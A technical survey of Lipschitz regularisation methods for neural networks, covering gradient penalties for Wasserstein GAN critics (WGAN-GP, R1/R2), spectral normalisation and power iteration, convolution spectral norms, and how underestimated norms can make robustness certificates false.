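In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues showed problems with weight clipping. They trained critics on several toy distributions until the critics stopped improving, using real data plus random noise as the fixed generated data. The clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the shape of the data, and clipping pushed their weights towards the limits, c and −c. In a second test, they trained 12-layer critics on points along a two-dimensional spiral, with c at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at every value of c. They saw similar problems when they replaced clipping with L2 weight decay, L1 weight decay or limits on the length of the weight vectors.

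Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, proved why the clipped critics are so simple. The best critic must use the full permitted slope somewhere. To reach the steepest slope that clipping allows, a clipped ReLU network must have every weight after the first layer equal to c and each column of the first weight matrix constant, at either c or −c. Such a critic depends on an image only through a single sum of its pixel values, each added or subtracted, and the best critic almost never has this form.

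### Penalising the input gradient

The Lipschitz constant of a critic is the largest length of its input gradient, the list of derivatives of its score with respect to each pixel. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore left the weights alone and added the gradient's length to the loss. Their method, WGAN-GP, updates the critic D as follows:

1. Draw a real image x, generate an image y from random noise, and draw a random number t between 0 and 1.
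2. Mix the two images pixel by pixel to get z = tx + (1 − t)y, a random point on the straight line between them.
3. Run D on z and backpropagate to the pixels, which gives the input gradient ∇D(z).
4. Compute the loss D(y) − D(x) + λ(‖∇D(z)‖ − 1)², with λ = 10.
5. Average the loss over a batch, differentiate it with respect to the weights and take a step with Adam.

After five critic updates, the generator takes one step in the direction that raises the critic's scores for its images. With λ = 10, the penalty is 0 for a gradient of length 1, 0.4 for length 1.2, and 40 for length 3.

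The penalty's target is exactly 1 because the best critic f has that slope wherever the optimal transport plan moves mass. If the plan moves mass between x and y, f differs between them by the full distance ‖x − y‖, which requires a slope of 1 along the whole line because f can never be steeper than that. Step 2 samples points on lines between real and generated images, but it pairs the images at random because the optimal plan is unknown.

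Step 5 takes the derivative of a derivative, a technique Drucker and LeCun used in 1992 under the name double backpropagation. The simplest case is a linear critic, D(x) = w·x. Its input gradient is w everywhere, so the penalty is λ(‖w‖ − 1)², which acts like weight decay with a target length of 1 instead of 0. In a ReLU network, the input gradient is a product of all the weight matrices, with some rows set to zero. The penalty therefore constrains the product rather than each layer, so one layer can stretch distances strongly if the others compensate.

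The second derivatives roughly double the work of a critic update. If running a batch forwards or backwards through the critic counts as one unit, the ordinary loss takes four units, two for the real batch and two for the generated batch. The penalty adds two units to obtain the input gradient at the mixed images, and about two more to backpropagate through that calculation. In Gulrajani and colleagues' timings, WGAN-GP converged more slowly than DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, though WGAN-GP also updates its critic five times as often as its generator. Second derivatives also rule out some activations. The researchers could train networks with ReLU but not with ELU, a curved activation whose slope has a kink. Replacing ELU with a very similar but smoother function fixed the problem.

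To test stability, Gulrajani and colleagues sampled 200 random architectures, varying depth, width, activation and normalisation, and trained each on 32×32 images with both the original GAN loss and WGAN-GP. They measured quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises clear and varied objects in the images. The table shows how many architectures beat each score.

| Inception Score above | Original GAN loss | WGAN-GP |
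|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 198 |
| 5 | 42 | 189 |
| 7 | 6 | 109 |
| 8 | 1 | 34 |

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" compares four methods on architectures chosen to show where its own method, WGAN-GP, succeeds, so the table is not a neutral comparison. WGAN-GP was the only one of the four to train every architecture on bedroom images with a single set of hyperparameters, including a pair of 101-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 it reached an Inception Score of 7.86, then the best result without class labels.

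WGAN-GP conflicts with batch normalisation, which makes the score of one image depend on the other images in its batch. The critic then has no separate input gradient for each image, so the penalty is no longer valid. Gulrajani and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the critic and recommended layer normalisation, which normalises each image separately. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) put batch normalisation back into the critic and trained it with the same penalty, and the best Inception Score fell to 6.29.

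### What a penalty leaves uncontrolled

Even a gradient penalty of zero does not bound the Lipschitz constant, because the penalty is computed only at sampled points. For example, f(x) = x has slope 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero when computed at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Adding a triangular spike of height 1 between 0.549 and 0.551 doesn't change the slope at any of those points, so the penalty stays zero, but the slope on the way up the spike is 1001.

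Random sampling would eventually find this spike, because it covers 0.2% of the interval between 0 and 1, and any sample that landed on it would have a penalty of about ten million at λ = 10. This safeguard disappears in high dimensions. In the 3,072-dimensional space of 32×32 colour images, a cone-shaped spike of height 1 and radius 0.1 has a slope of 10, but it fits inside a cube of side 0.2, which fills less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of a cube of side 1. If samples were spread evenly, the spike would add practically nothing to the average penalty, and no training run would ever hit it.

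*Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) makes the same objection to WGAN-GP, that a finite number of training steps leaves "significant parts of the support domain not examined at all".

As Bhaskara, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *GraN-GAN*, the sampled region also moves as the generator changes, so the penalty can stop constraining regions it constrained earlier.

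Even at the sampled points, the slope need not settle at 1, because the critic gains from a steeper one. If the critic has slope K everywhere along the sampled lines, its loss is about −KW + λ(K − 1)², where W is the Wasserstein distance. This is smallest at

K = 1 + W/(2λ).

With λ = 10 and W = 20, the slope settles at 2, and it approaches 1 only as the generated images approach the real ones. Terjék trained critics with two kinds of penalty meant to keep the gradient length at or below 1, and in both cases it converged to about 5.

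### One-sided and zero-centred penalties

Petzka and colleagues accepted the idea of a gradient penalty but disputed its target. The best critic has slope 1 along lines between images that the cheapest plan pairs up, while WGAN-GP pairs images at random. The best critic can also have kinks, like the one at 6 in Fleuret's example, and forcing a smooth network to have slope 1 close to a kink distorts it. They proposed a one-sided penalty, max(0, ‖∇D(z)‖ − 1)², which punishes only slopes above 1. Their Inception Scores on CIFAR-10 were higher with it at each of these penalty weights:

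| λ | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The differences are small, and Gulrajani and colleagues had instead found a slight but statistically insignificant advantage for the two-sided penalty, which did better in 100 trials, while the one-sided penalty did better in 77. A measurement by Petzka and colleagues may explain why the choice matters so little. At λ = 5, where WGAN-GP trains well, slopes below 1 contributed almost nothing to its penalty, so it already behaved like the one-sided version.

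Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, raised a more basic objection: the target should be 0. They studied the smallest possible GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is D(x) = ψx. Near the solution θ = ψ = 0, training with very small steps follows

dθ/dt = −aψ and dψ/dt = aθ,

where a is a constant set by the loss. The quantity θ² + ψ² never changes under these equations, so the pair circles the solution for ever. The slope ψ is steepest at the moment when θ reaches 0, and it carries the generator straight past the target.

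Adding γψ²/2 to the discriminator's loss changes the second equation to dψ/dt = aθ − γψ. Now θ² + ψ² shrinks at the rate 2γψ², so θ and ψ spiral in to the solution. A penalty centred on 1 pulls ψ towards 1 or −1, but the generator stops changing only where ψ is 0, so the two do not settle at the solution. Mescheder and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of critic updates per generator update, neither weight clipping nor WGAN-GP converges on this example.

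Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) proposed two gradient penalties for full-sized GANs. R1 is γ/2 times the average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real images, where D is the discriminator, and R2 is the same quantity averaged over generated images. They proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the learning rate is small. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly. With R1, they trained GANs on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on 1024×1024 faces, where unregularised training soon produced only a few kinds of image.

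*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives another reason to centre the penalty on zero. A squared penalty is smallest when the slope is spread evenly, so it discourages a discriminator that is steep in some places and flat in others. According to the paper, a generator cannot find real data where the slope vanishes.

The R1 and R2 penalties push the discriminator's gradient towards zero at real and generated samples respectively, and set no target for it elsewhere. Unlike earlier methods, they do not aim for a particular Lipschitz constant, so the term "Lipschitz regularisation" fits them only loosely.

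### Worst-case pairs and gradient normalisation

A more literal approach is to penalise the ratio |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ whenever it exceeds 1. Petzka and colleagues tried this with pairs of real and generated images, and it did considerably worse than the gradient penalty on CIFAR-10. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of the size of the full gradient.

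Terjék made the method work by searching for a pair of images with a high ratio of score change to distance. Starting from an image and a random direction, the method uses one extra backpropagation to approximate the direction in which the critic's score changes fastest. It then moves the image a random distance in that direction and penalises the ratio if it is above 1. On CIFAR-10 this gave an Inception Score of 8.34 and a Fréchet Inception Distance of 12.96, for which a lower value is better. The published figures for WGAN-GP, which Terjék did not rerun, were 7.86 and 18.86. With batch normalisation in the critic, which had ruined WGAN-GP's results, the new penalty's best Inception Score was 8.71. On 1024×1024 faces it did worse than the gradient penalty, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 14.65 against 8.69. Terjék puts its running time close to that of other gradient penalties, and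 says that spectral normalisation, which rescales the weight matrices, takes much less computation than any of them.

In 2021 two groups tried to turn the soft penalty into a hard limit by dividing the critic's output by its own gradient. Wu, Shuai and colleagues, in *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replace the critic f with

f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + |f(x)|).

Within a region where a ReLU network is linear, ∇f is constant, and the slope of the new function is (‖∇f‖ / (‖∇f‖ + |f|))², which is at most 1. They describe this as a hard 1-Lipschitz constraint.

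That description is wrong at the borders between regions. For example, f(x) = x + 1 + 2 ReLU(x) is continuous and equals 1 at x = 0. Its slope is 1 to the left of 0 and 3 to the right, so the normalised function jumps there from 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 to 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25 and therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Bhaskara and colleagues, who developed a similar formula independently, acknowledge that their version is discontinuous and not guaranteed to be globally 1-Lipschitz.

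The jumps do not seem to harm image generation. When Wu and colleagues replaced spectral normalisation with their method in the discriminator of BigGAN, a large image generator, the Fréchet Inception Distance on CIFAR-10 improved from 14.73 to 10.05. Bhaskara and colleagues measured slopes between points some distance apart, probably on opposite sides of such borders, and found them well behaved. However, neither formula could be used to certify robustness.

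### Jacobian penalties for classifiers

A classifier has one score per class, so its input gradient is a Jacobian with one row per class. Penalising the squared Frobenius norm of this matrix at the training images also limits its spectral norm there. Computing every row would take one backward pass per class, but a single pass can estimate the squared norm by backpropagating v·f(x), the dot product of the C scores with a random unit vector v. The squared length of the resulting gradient, multiplied by C, equals the squared Frobenius norm on average.

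Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida used this estimate in 2019 and reported that it made classifiers more robust to random and adversarial changes in the input, without a severe loss of accuracy. The spike argument also applies here, so certifying the answers of a classifier trained this way still requires a separately computed bound.

### Whether critics measure the Wasserstein distance

The theory behind these penalties assumes that the critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, but several studies found that it does so badly. Gulrajani and colleagues found that after training on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critic's estimates for training images and new images diverged, with both clipping and the penalty. In 2019 Mallasto and colleagues tested another way of computing the dual formula that needs no explicit Lipschitz constraint. It estimated the distance more accurately but did not generate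 the best images.

Stanczuk and colleagues concluded in 2021 that Wasserstein GANs succeed because they fail to approximate the Wasserstein distance. They argued that minimising this distance is not desirable for images, partly because Euclidean distance between pixel values is a poor guide to how different two pictures look.

Korotin and colleagues offered a partial defence in 2022. They trained the popular kinds of critic on pairs of distributions for which they already knew the correct distance and the best critic. The critics estimated the distance poorly, but to some extent they could still be used to minimise it. This is possible because the generator uses only the critic's slope at the generated images, which can point the right way even when the estimated distance is wrong.

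Mescheder and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a smooth discriminator matters more than estimating the Wasserstein distance. The R1 penalty stabilised GANs trained with the original loss, which does not estimate that distance.

### Gradient penalties in recent systems

By the mid-2020s, diffusion models had replaced GANs in most image generation, but zero-centred penalties remained in use. *Image Generation Models*, a March 2026 technical history, presents zero-centred penalties and added noise as the two ways to make GAN training converge locally.

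*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) builds on the R1 and R2 penalties. Its model, R3GAN, uses a loss that scores each real image relative to a generated one, which discourages the generator from ignoring parts of the data. The paper proves that gradient descent on this loss alone does not always converge, and adds both penalties to fix this. R1 alone does not constrain the discriminator's slope at generated images, which early in training lie far from the real ones. The paper also argues that WGAN-GP fails to converge because its target slope of 1 keeps the discriminator sloped even after the generator has matched the data.

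Very large discriminators made second derivatives an obstacle, since much of the software for training big transformers does not support them. Lin and colleagues at ByteDance avoided them in 2025 when they trained a model that generates a short video in a single step. They add a little random noise n, of size σ per coordinate, to a real sample x and penalise

(D(x) − D(x + n))².

For small σ, D(x + n) − D(x) is about n·∇D(x), and the mean of its square is about σ²‖∇D(x)‖². The penalty is therefore R1 up to a constant factor, and it requires only one more ordinary pass through the discriminator. It is noisier than R1 because each sample measures the gradient along only one random direction.

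Robotics researchers use the same kind of penalty to stop jerky movement. A control policy trained in simulation often reacts sharply to tiny changes in its sensor readings, which can make a real robot's motors shake. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained walking controllers for humanoid robots with a penalty on the squared gradient of the log-probability of each action with respect to the robot's observations. The penalty replaced hand-tuned smoothness rewards and filters, and the controllers ran on real robots. The researchers call these policies "Lipschitz-constrained", but the penalty applies only to states the robot visits in simulation, so it doesn't limit how sharply the controller can react to other readings.

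## Spectral regularisation and spectral normalisation since 2017

A gradient penalty limits a network's slope only at the inputs sampled in training. Limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices works at every input, because the product of these norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In 2017 and 2018 researchers published three ways to control the spectral norm during training: penalise it, project the weights back after each step, or divide the weights by it inside the layer. The third method, spectral normalisation, became a standard part of GANs. Its usual implementation does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1, because its estimate of the spectral norm can be too low and, for convolutions, it uses the norm of the reshaped kernel instead of the norm of the full convolution matrix.

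### Three update rules

σ is the spectral norm of a weight matrix W. The unit vector v is the direction that W stretches most, and the unit vector u is the direction of Wv, so Wv = σu. As before, G is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate.

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add λ/2 times σ² to the loss for every layer. The gradient of σ²/2 is σuvᵀ, where uvᵀ is the matrix that sends v to u and sends every direction perpendicular to v to zero. The training step becomes

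W ← W − η(G + λσuvᵀ).

If G is zero, this multiplies the largest singular value by 1 − ηλ and leaves the others unchanged, whereas weight decay shrinks them all. Like weight decay, it sets no limit on the largest singular value in advance.

Henry Gouk and colleagues set a limit c in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. After each ordinary training step they apply

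W ← W / max(1, σ/c).

If a matrix's norm exceeds c, the method shrinks the matrix until its norm equals c. Otherwise, the matrix is unchanged. With d layers, the product bound is then at most c to the power d. The method applies the same rule to the gains of batch normalisation layers.

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, leave the stored matrix W free and compute the layer's output with W/σ. Backpropagation has to pass through the division. If H is the gradient with respect to W/σ, the gradient for the stored matrix is

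(1/σ)(H − s uvᵀ),

where s is the sum of the products of matching entries of H and W/σ. The second term cancels any attempt to change the largest singular value of W/σ, which is always 1.

Take the matrix diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. With no gradient from the loss and ηλ = 0.1, one step of each rule gives:

| Rule | Matrix the layer uses afterwards |
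|---|---|
| Weight decay | diag(1.8, 0.9) |
| Spectral norm penalty | diag(1.8, 1) |
| Projection with limit 1 | diag(1, 0.5) |
| Spectral normalisation | diag(1, 0.5), with diag(2, 1) still in storage |

Projection and normalisation differ on small matrices. Projection leaves diag(0.4, 0.2) alone, while normalisation enlarges it to diag(1, 0.5).

### Power iteration

All three rules need σ at every training step. A full singular value decomposition would give σ exactly, but it is too slow to run on every layer at every step. Power iteration is a faster way to estimate σ. It multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ in turn, rescales the vector to length 1 after each multiplication, and takes the length just before rescaling as the estimate.

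For diag(2, 1) the transpose is the same matrix, so every multiplication doubles the first coordinate. Starting from (1, 1)/√2:

1. The product is (2, 1)/√2, of length √(5/2), or 1.58. Rescaling gives (2, 1)/√5.
2. The product is (4, 1)/√5, of length √(17/5), or 1.84. Rescaling gives (4, 1)/√17.
3. The product is (8, 1)/√17, of length √(65/17), or 1.96.

The vector turns towards (1, 0), the direction of greatest stretch, and the estimates approach 2 from below. They can never exceed 2, the spectral norm, because the matrix cannot stretch a vector of length 1 beyond that. The error falls by a factor of about four per multiplication here because the second singular value is half the first. Convergence is slower when the two singular values are close, but the estimate is then nearly right once the vector has lost its smaller components.

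Power iteration from a fresh random vector can badly underestimate the largest singular value of a large matrix. Suppose a 1000×1000 matrix has one singular value of 2 and 999 of 1. A typical random vector has about a thousandth of its squared length along the top singular direction, so the first estimate is about 1.00, half the true value. The estimate reaches 1.99 only after nine multiplications.

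Both Miyato papers avoid this by keeping the vector from one training step to the next. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so the old vector is still a good starting point, and one round per step (a multiplication by W and one by Wᵀ) is enough to follow the top direction. For a 1000×1000 layer, a round takes about 2 million scalar multiplications, compared with roughly 190 million for a forward and backward pass through the layer with a batch of 64 examples.

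Miyato and colleagues checked the result by tracking the norms of the seven convolutional layers in a discriminator. The norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, although two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. Gouk and colleagues also used one round of power iteration per step, and when they ran it to convergence they found some layers slightly above their limit of 4.

### The penalty and the projection in classifiers

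Yoshida and Miyato wanted to improve accuracy on new data rather than produce certificates. They trained image classifiers with batches of 64 and of 4,096 examples, since large batches speed up parallel training but tend to reduce test accuracy. They used a grid search to choose a λ for each method that worked reasonably well in every setting, 0.01 for the spectral penalty and 0.0001 for weight decay, so neither was tuned separately for each network. VGGNet, NIN and DenseNet are convolutional architectures, and the figures are test accuracies.

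| Network and dataset | Batch | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 64.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
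| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

The spectral penalty outperformed weight decay in six of the eight settings, by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points. Weight decay did better in the other two, both with small batches, by less than one percentage point. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. With large batches, though, the spectral penalty did better on all four networks.

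Yoshida and Miyato also plotted the singular values of one DenseNet weight matrix. Weight decay lowered the whole curve but left a few values much larger than the rest, while the spectral penalty flattened it. They argue that weight decay discards information about the input by shrinking every direction, so the network fits the training data less well. They also found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input shrank on training images during training but grew on test images, along with the gap between training and test accuracy. A penalty on gradients at the training images alone would therefore not have addressed the growth on test images.

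Gouk and colleagues compared projection with dropout and with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, but not with weight decay. These test accuracies, from the 2021 version of their paper, are for Euclidean distance. WRN is a wide residual network, and SINS-10 is a set of 96×96 images from ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | No constraint | Spectral penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
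| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| VGG-style, SINS-10 | 63.7% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| WRN, SINS-10 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 75.9% |

Projection helped most in networks without residual connections and when data were scarce. With only 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the VGG network trained with projection was about ten points more accurate than the weaker baselines. Part of projection's advantage over the penalty may come from the batch normalisation gains, which the penalty does not constrain. The limit has to be chosen carefully, because a value even slightly too small ruined accuracy and the best values differed widely between datasets.

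These limits are also far above 1. The VGG19 network in the 2018 experiments used c = 4. Nineteen layers at that limit would have a product bound of about 270 billion, which is known in advance but too large to be useful for a certificate.

In the 2021 timings, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 40 seconds without a constraint, 48 with the spectral penalty and 52 with projection. Gouk and colleagues also built versions that measure distance by the sum or the maximum of the coordinate changes. The norm of a matrix is then its largest column sum or row sum of absolute values, respectively. Software can compute these norms exactly, and an epoch took 42 seconds. They recommend these versions for anyone who wants a guaranteed limit.

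### Spectral normalisation in GANs

Miyato and colleagues applied their rule to the discriminator and compared it with other constraints on the same convolutional architecture. They tried six optimiser settings and reported the best one for each method. Higher Inception Scores and lower Fréchet Inception Distances (FID) are better.

| Constraint on the discriminator | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 score | STL-10 FID |
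|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Weight normalisation | 6.84 | 34.7 | 7.16 | 73.4 |
| Orthonormal penalty | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |

These experiments did not include weight decay. The closest method tested was division by the Frobenius norm. Miyato and colleagues combined it with WGAN-GP, and training collapsed early.

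Weight normalisation scales each row of the weight matrix to length 1, which fixes the sum of the squared singular values at the number of rows. Under this constraint, the largest singular value is greatest when the matrix has rank one, so training for a strong response favours discriminators that use only one feature. Spectral normalisation removes this pressure because the smaller singular values can grow without reducing the largest. In the trained discriminators, weight clipping and weight normalisation left most layers with a few dominant singular values, while spectral normalisation spread them more evenly.

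The orthonormal penalty pushes every singular value towards 1, and it did better than spectral normalisation on STL-10 for the same number of updates. But when Miyato and colleagues widened the last layer, its results worsened, while those with spectral normalisation held steady. This may be because the penalty forces the discriminator to use unnecessary features.

Spectral normalisation had a clearer advantage in its robustness to the optimiser's settings. It still worked at the three most aggressive settings, all with a learning rate of 0.001, where WGAN-GP failed. It took only 10 to 20% more time than weight normalisation on CIFAR-10. On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, GANs with no normalisation or with layer normalisation collapsed at the start of training, while the spectrally normalised GAN reached an Inception Score of 21.1. Miyato and colleagues believed it was the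 first to produce decent ImageNet images from a single generator and discriminator.

Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties can also work together. Adding spectral normalisation, with a learned scale for each layer, to WGAN-GP raised its CIFAR-10 score from 6.68 to 7.20 on a small network, but by only 0.05 on a larger residual network.

### The norm of a convolution

Both Miyato papers compute the spectral norm of a convolutional layer's kernel after reshaping it into a matrix with one row per output channel. This norm can differ from the norm of the convolution. For example, with one channel and a 3×3 kernel of ones, the reshaped kernel is a row of nine ones, with norm √9 = 3. But if every pixel of an image has the value 1, every output pixel is 9 (ignoring the edges), so the convolution stretches this image by 9. Dividing the kernel by 3 therefore leaves a layer with a Lipschitz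 constant of 3. Brau and colleagues wrongly describe the method as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself.

The true norm of a 3×3 convolution is at most 3 times the reshaped norm. The convolution is equivalent to cutting out the 3×3 patch around each pixel, then multiplying every patch by the reshaped kernel. Each pixel appears in nine patches, so the patches together have nine times the squared length of the image, or three times its length. The kernel of ones reaches this maximum. A 4×4 kernel with a stride of 2 covers each pixel four times, so its factor is 2.

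In the small discriminator of Miyato and colleagues, normalising by the reshaped norm bounds the Lipschitz constant of four convolutions by 3 and of three others by 2. Even with perfect estimates of the reshaped norms, the guaranteed bound for the network is therefore 3⁴ × 2³ = 648, not 1. They note that the reshaped norm and the convolution's true norm differ by a fixed factor. This matters little when the aim is better images.

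Gouk and colleagues found the two norms "very different" for every random kernel they tried. They solve this by running power iteration through the convolution itself. Multiplying by W is an ordinary convolution, and multiplying by Wᵀ is the transposed convolution that backpropagation already uses. One round takes about as much computation as processing one training example and accounts for stride and padding automatically.

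Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to compute the exact spectral norm of a convolutional layer. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If the edges wrap around, a convolution changes the size and phase of each wave but not its frequency, so we can treat each frequency separately. For a single channel, the singular values are the magnitudes of the kernel's Fourier transform at each frequency.

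For the kernel of ones on a 4×4 image, the gain along one axis is |1 + 2cos ω|, which is 3, 1, 1 and 1 for ω = 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Multiplying the gains for the two axes gives sixteen singular values: 9 once, 3 six times and 1 nine times. The largest, 9, is the true norm. The root mean square of all sixteen, √(144/16) = 3, is the reshaped norm.

With several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The singular values of all these matrices together are the singular values of the convolution. For 64 channels and a 32×32 image, this replaces one matrix with 4.3 billion entries by 1,024 matrices of size 64×64. The averaging argument also carries over, so with wrap-around edges the reshaped norm is never larger than the true norm. Gouk and colleagues (2021) call the reshaped norm a loose upper bound, but it is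 a lower bound.

The Fourier method has limits:

- Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) treats the wrap-around values as an approximation and proposes a correction. The error is small for large images. With zero padding, the kernel of ones has a norm of 8.95 on a 32×32 image and 6.85 on a 4×4 one.
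- For strides above 1, *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) knows of no practical way to list all the singular values, and uses power iteration for the largest and smallest.
- The method costs much less than decomposing the full matrix, as *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) notes, but still a lot to repeat at every step. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) lowers the cost until it grows only linearly with the size of the problem, using the fact that a convolution treats every position alike.

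Upper bounds take even less computation. For a 3×3 kernel, the patch argument gives an upper bound of 3 times the norm of the reshaped kernel, and *Fantastic Four* (2019) derives four differentiable bounds of this kind by reshaping the kernel in different ways. The column and row sums of Gouk and colleagues give another bound, because the spectral norm of any matrix is at most the square root of its largest absolute column sum times its largest absolute row sum. For the kernel of ones, both sums are 9 and the bound is exact.

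### Underestimates and false certificates

A slightly low estimate of σ does little harm in training, but it can make a certificate false, because it lowers the Lipschitz bound L and so inflates the certified radius M/(√2 L).

For example, two multiplications in the power iteration above gave an estimate of 1.84 for the spectral norm of diag(2, 1). Dividing the matrix by 1.84 leaves a spectral norm of 1.085. Ten such layers have a product bound of 2.25 instead of the intended 1. With a margin of 3, the program would certify a radius of 2.1, although the product bound guarantees only 0.94.

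An upper bound remains valid if it uses an overestimated Lipschitz constant. Gouk and colleagues took the Lipschitz constant of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, to be 1. Luo and colleagues corrected it to 1/2, so a bound that used the old figure was twice as large as necessary.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that approaches σ from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then replaces W by WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of those of W, computes the Frobenius norm again, and takes a square root to undo the squaring. Repeating this widens the gap between the largest singular value and the rest, until the largest accounts for nearly the whole Frobenius norm. For diag(2, 1), the matrices are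 diag(2, 1), diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1), and the bounds are √5, 17^(1/4) and 257^(1/8).

| Estimate for diag(2, 1) | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.58 | 2.236 |
| Second | 1.84 | 2.031 |
| Third | 1.96 | 2.001 |

The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal. For a 1000×1000 orthogonal matrix the first bound is 31.6, and it takes six squarings to reach 1.055 and ten to reach 1.003. Each squaring multiplies two whole matrices, which takes far more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector. For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues use the same wrap-around structure as the Fourier method. They report better precision with less computation than competing methods. The bound is differentiable, so it can also serve as a training penalty. A network trained with power iteration can still have a sound certificate if a method like this is applied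 once to the final weights.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved their certification program correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. According to Brau and colleagues, the work exposed exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a 2021 method for training networks that certify their own answers. In one demonstration, the GloRo code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certificate allowed.

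Rounding is a further difficulty because the theorem behind the certificate assumes exact real arithmetic, while computers round every result, both in the certifier and in the network itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem. Brau and colleagues warn that in LipNeXt, a 2026 network that uses low-precision arithmetic to reduce the computation its constraint requires, the validity of the Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout training.

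### What division loses

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value, σ, sets that value to 1 but rescales all the others too. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, normalisation reduces the 999 to 0.1, so the layer shrinks its input tenfold in every direction but one. Capping only the values above the limit would avoid this, but doing so directly requires a full singular value decomposition (a newer method is covered below with the Muon optimiser).

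The losses compound with depth. Normalising diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) gives diag(1, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1). Each has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but applied in sequence, they halve every input. Ten such pairs shrink every input by a factor of about 1,000.

The same effect occurs with random matrices. A large square matrix with independent random entries has a spectral norm about twice the factor by which it stretches a typical vector, so after normalisation each layer halves the length of a typical vector. By random-matrix theory, the Lipschitz constant of ten such layers without activations is about 0.005, although the product bound is still 1. Certifying this network with L = 1 is valid, but its margins are so small that the certified radii are tiny. Orthogonal layers address this problem by keeping every singular value at 1.

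### Why normalisation stabilises training

Miyato and colleagues justified their method by the Lipschitz constant, but their loose treatment of convolutions suggests that it does not work by enforcing a strict constant of 1. In 2021, Zinan Lin, Vyas Sekar and Giulia Fanti showed that spectral normalisation keeps gradients from exploding. It also keeps the weights, throughout training, close to the size that LeCun initialisation sets at the start to stop gradients from vanishing. Their analysis also explains why stricter versions, which divide by the true norm of the convolution, do worse in GANs without extra tuning. The true norm is larger, so the weights become smaller and the gradients weaker.

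Dividing by σ also makes the layer's function independent of the scale of the stored matrix, as batch normalisation does, so weight decay on that matrix only changes the effective learning rate.

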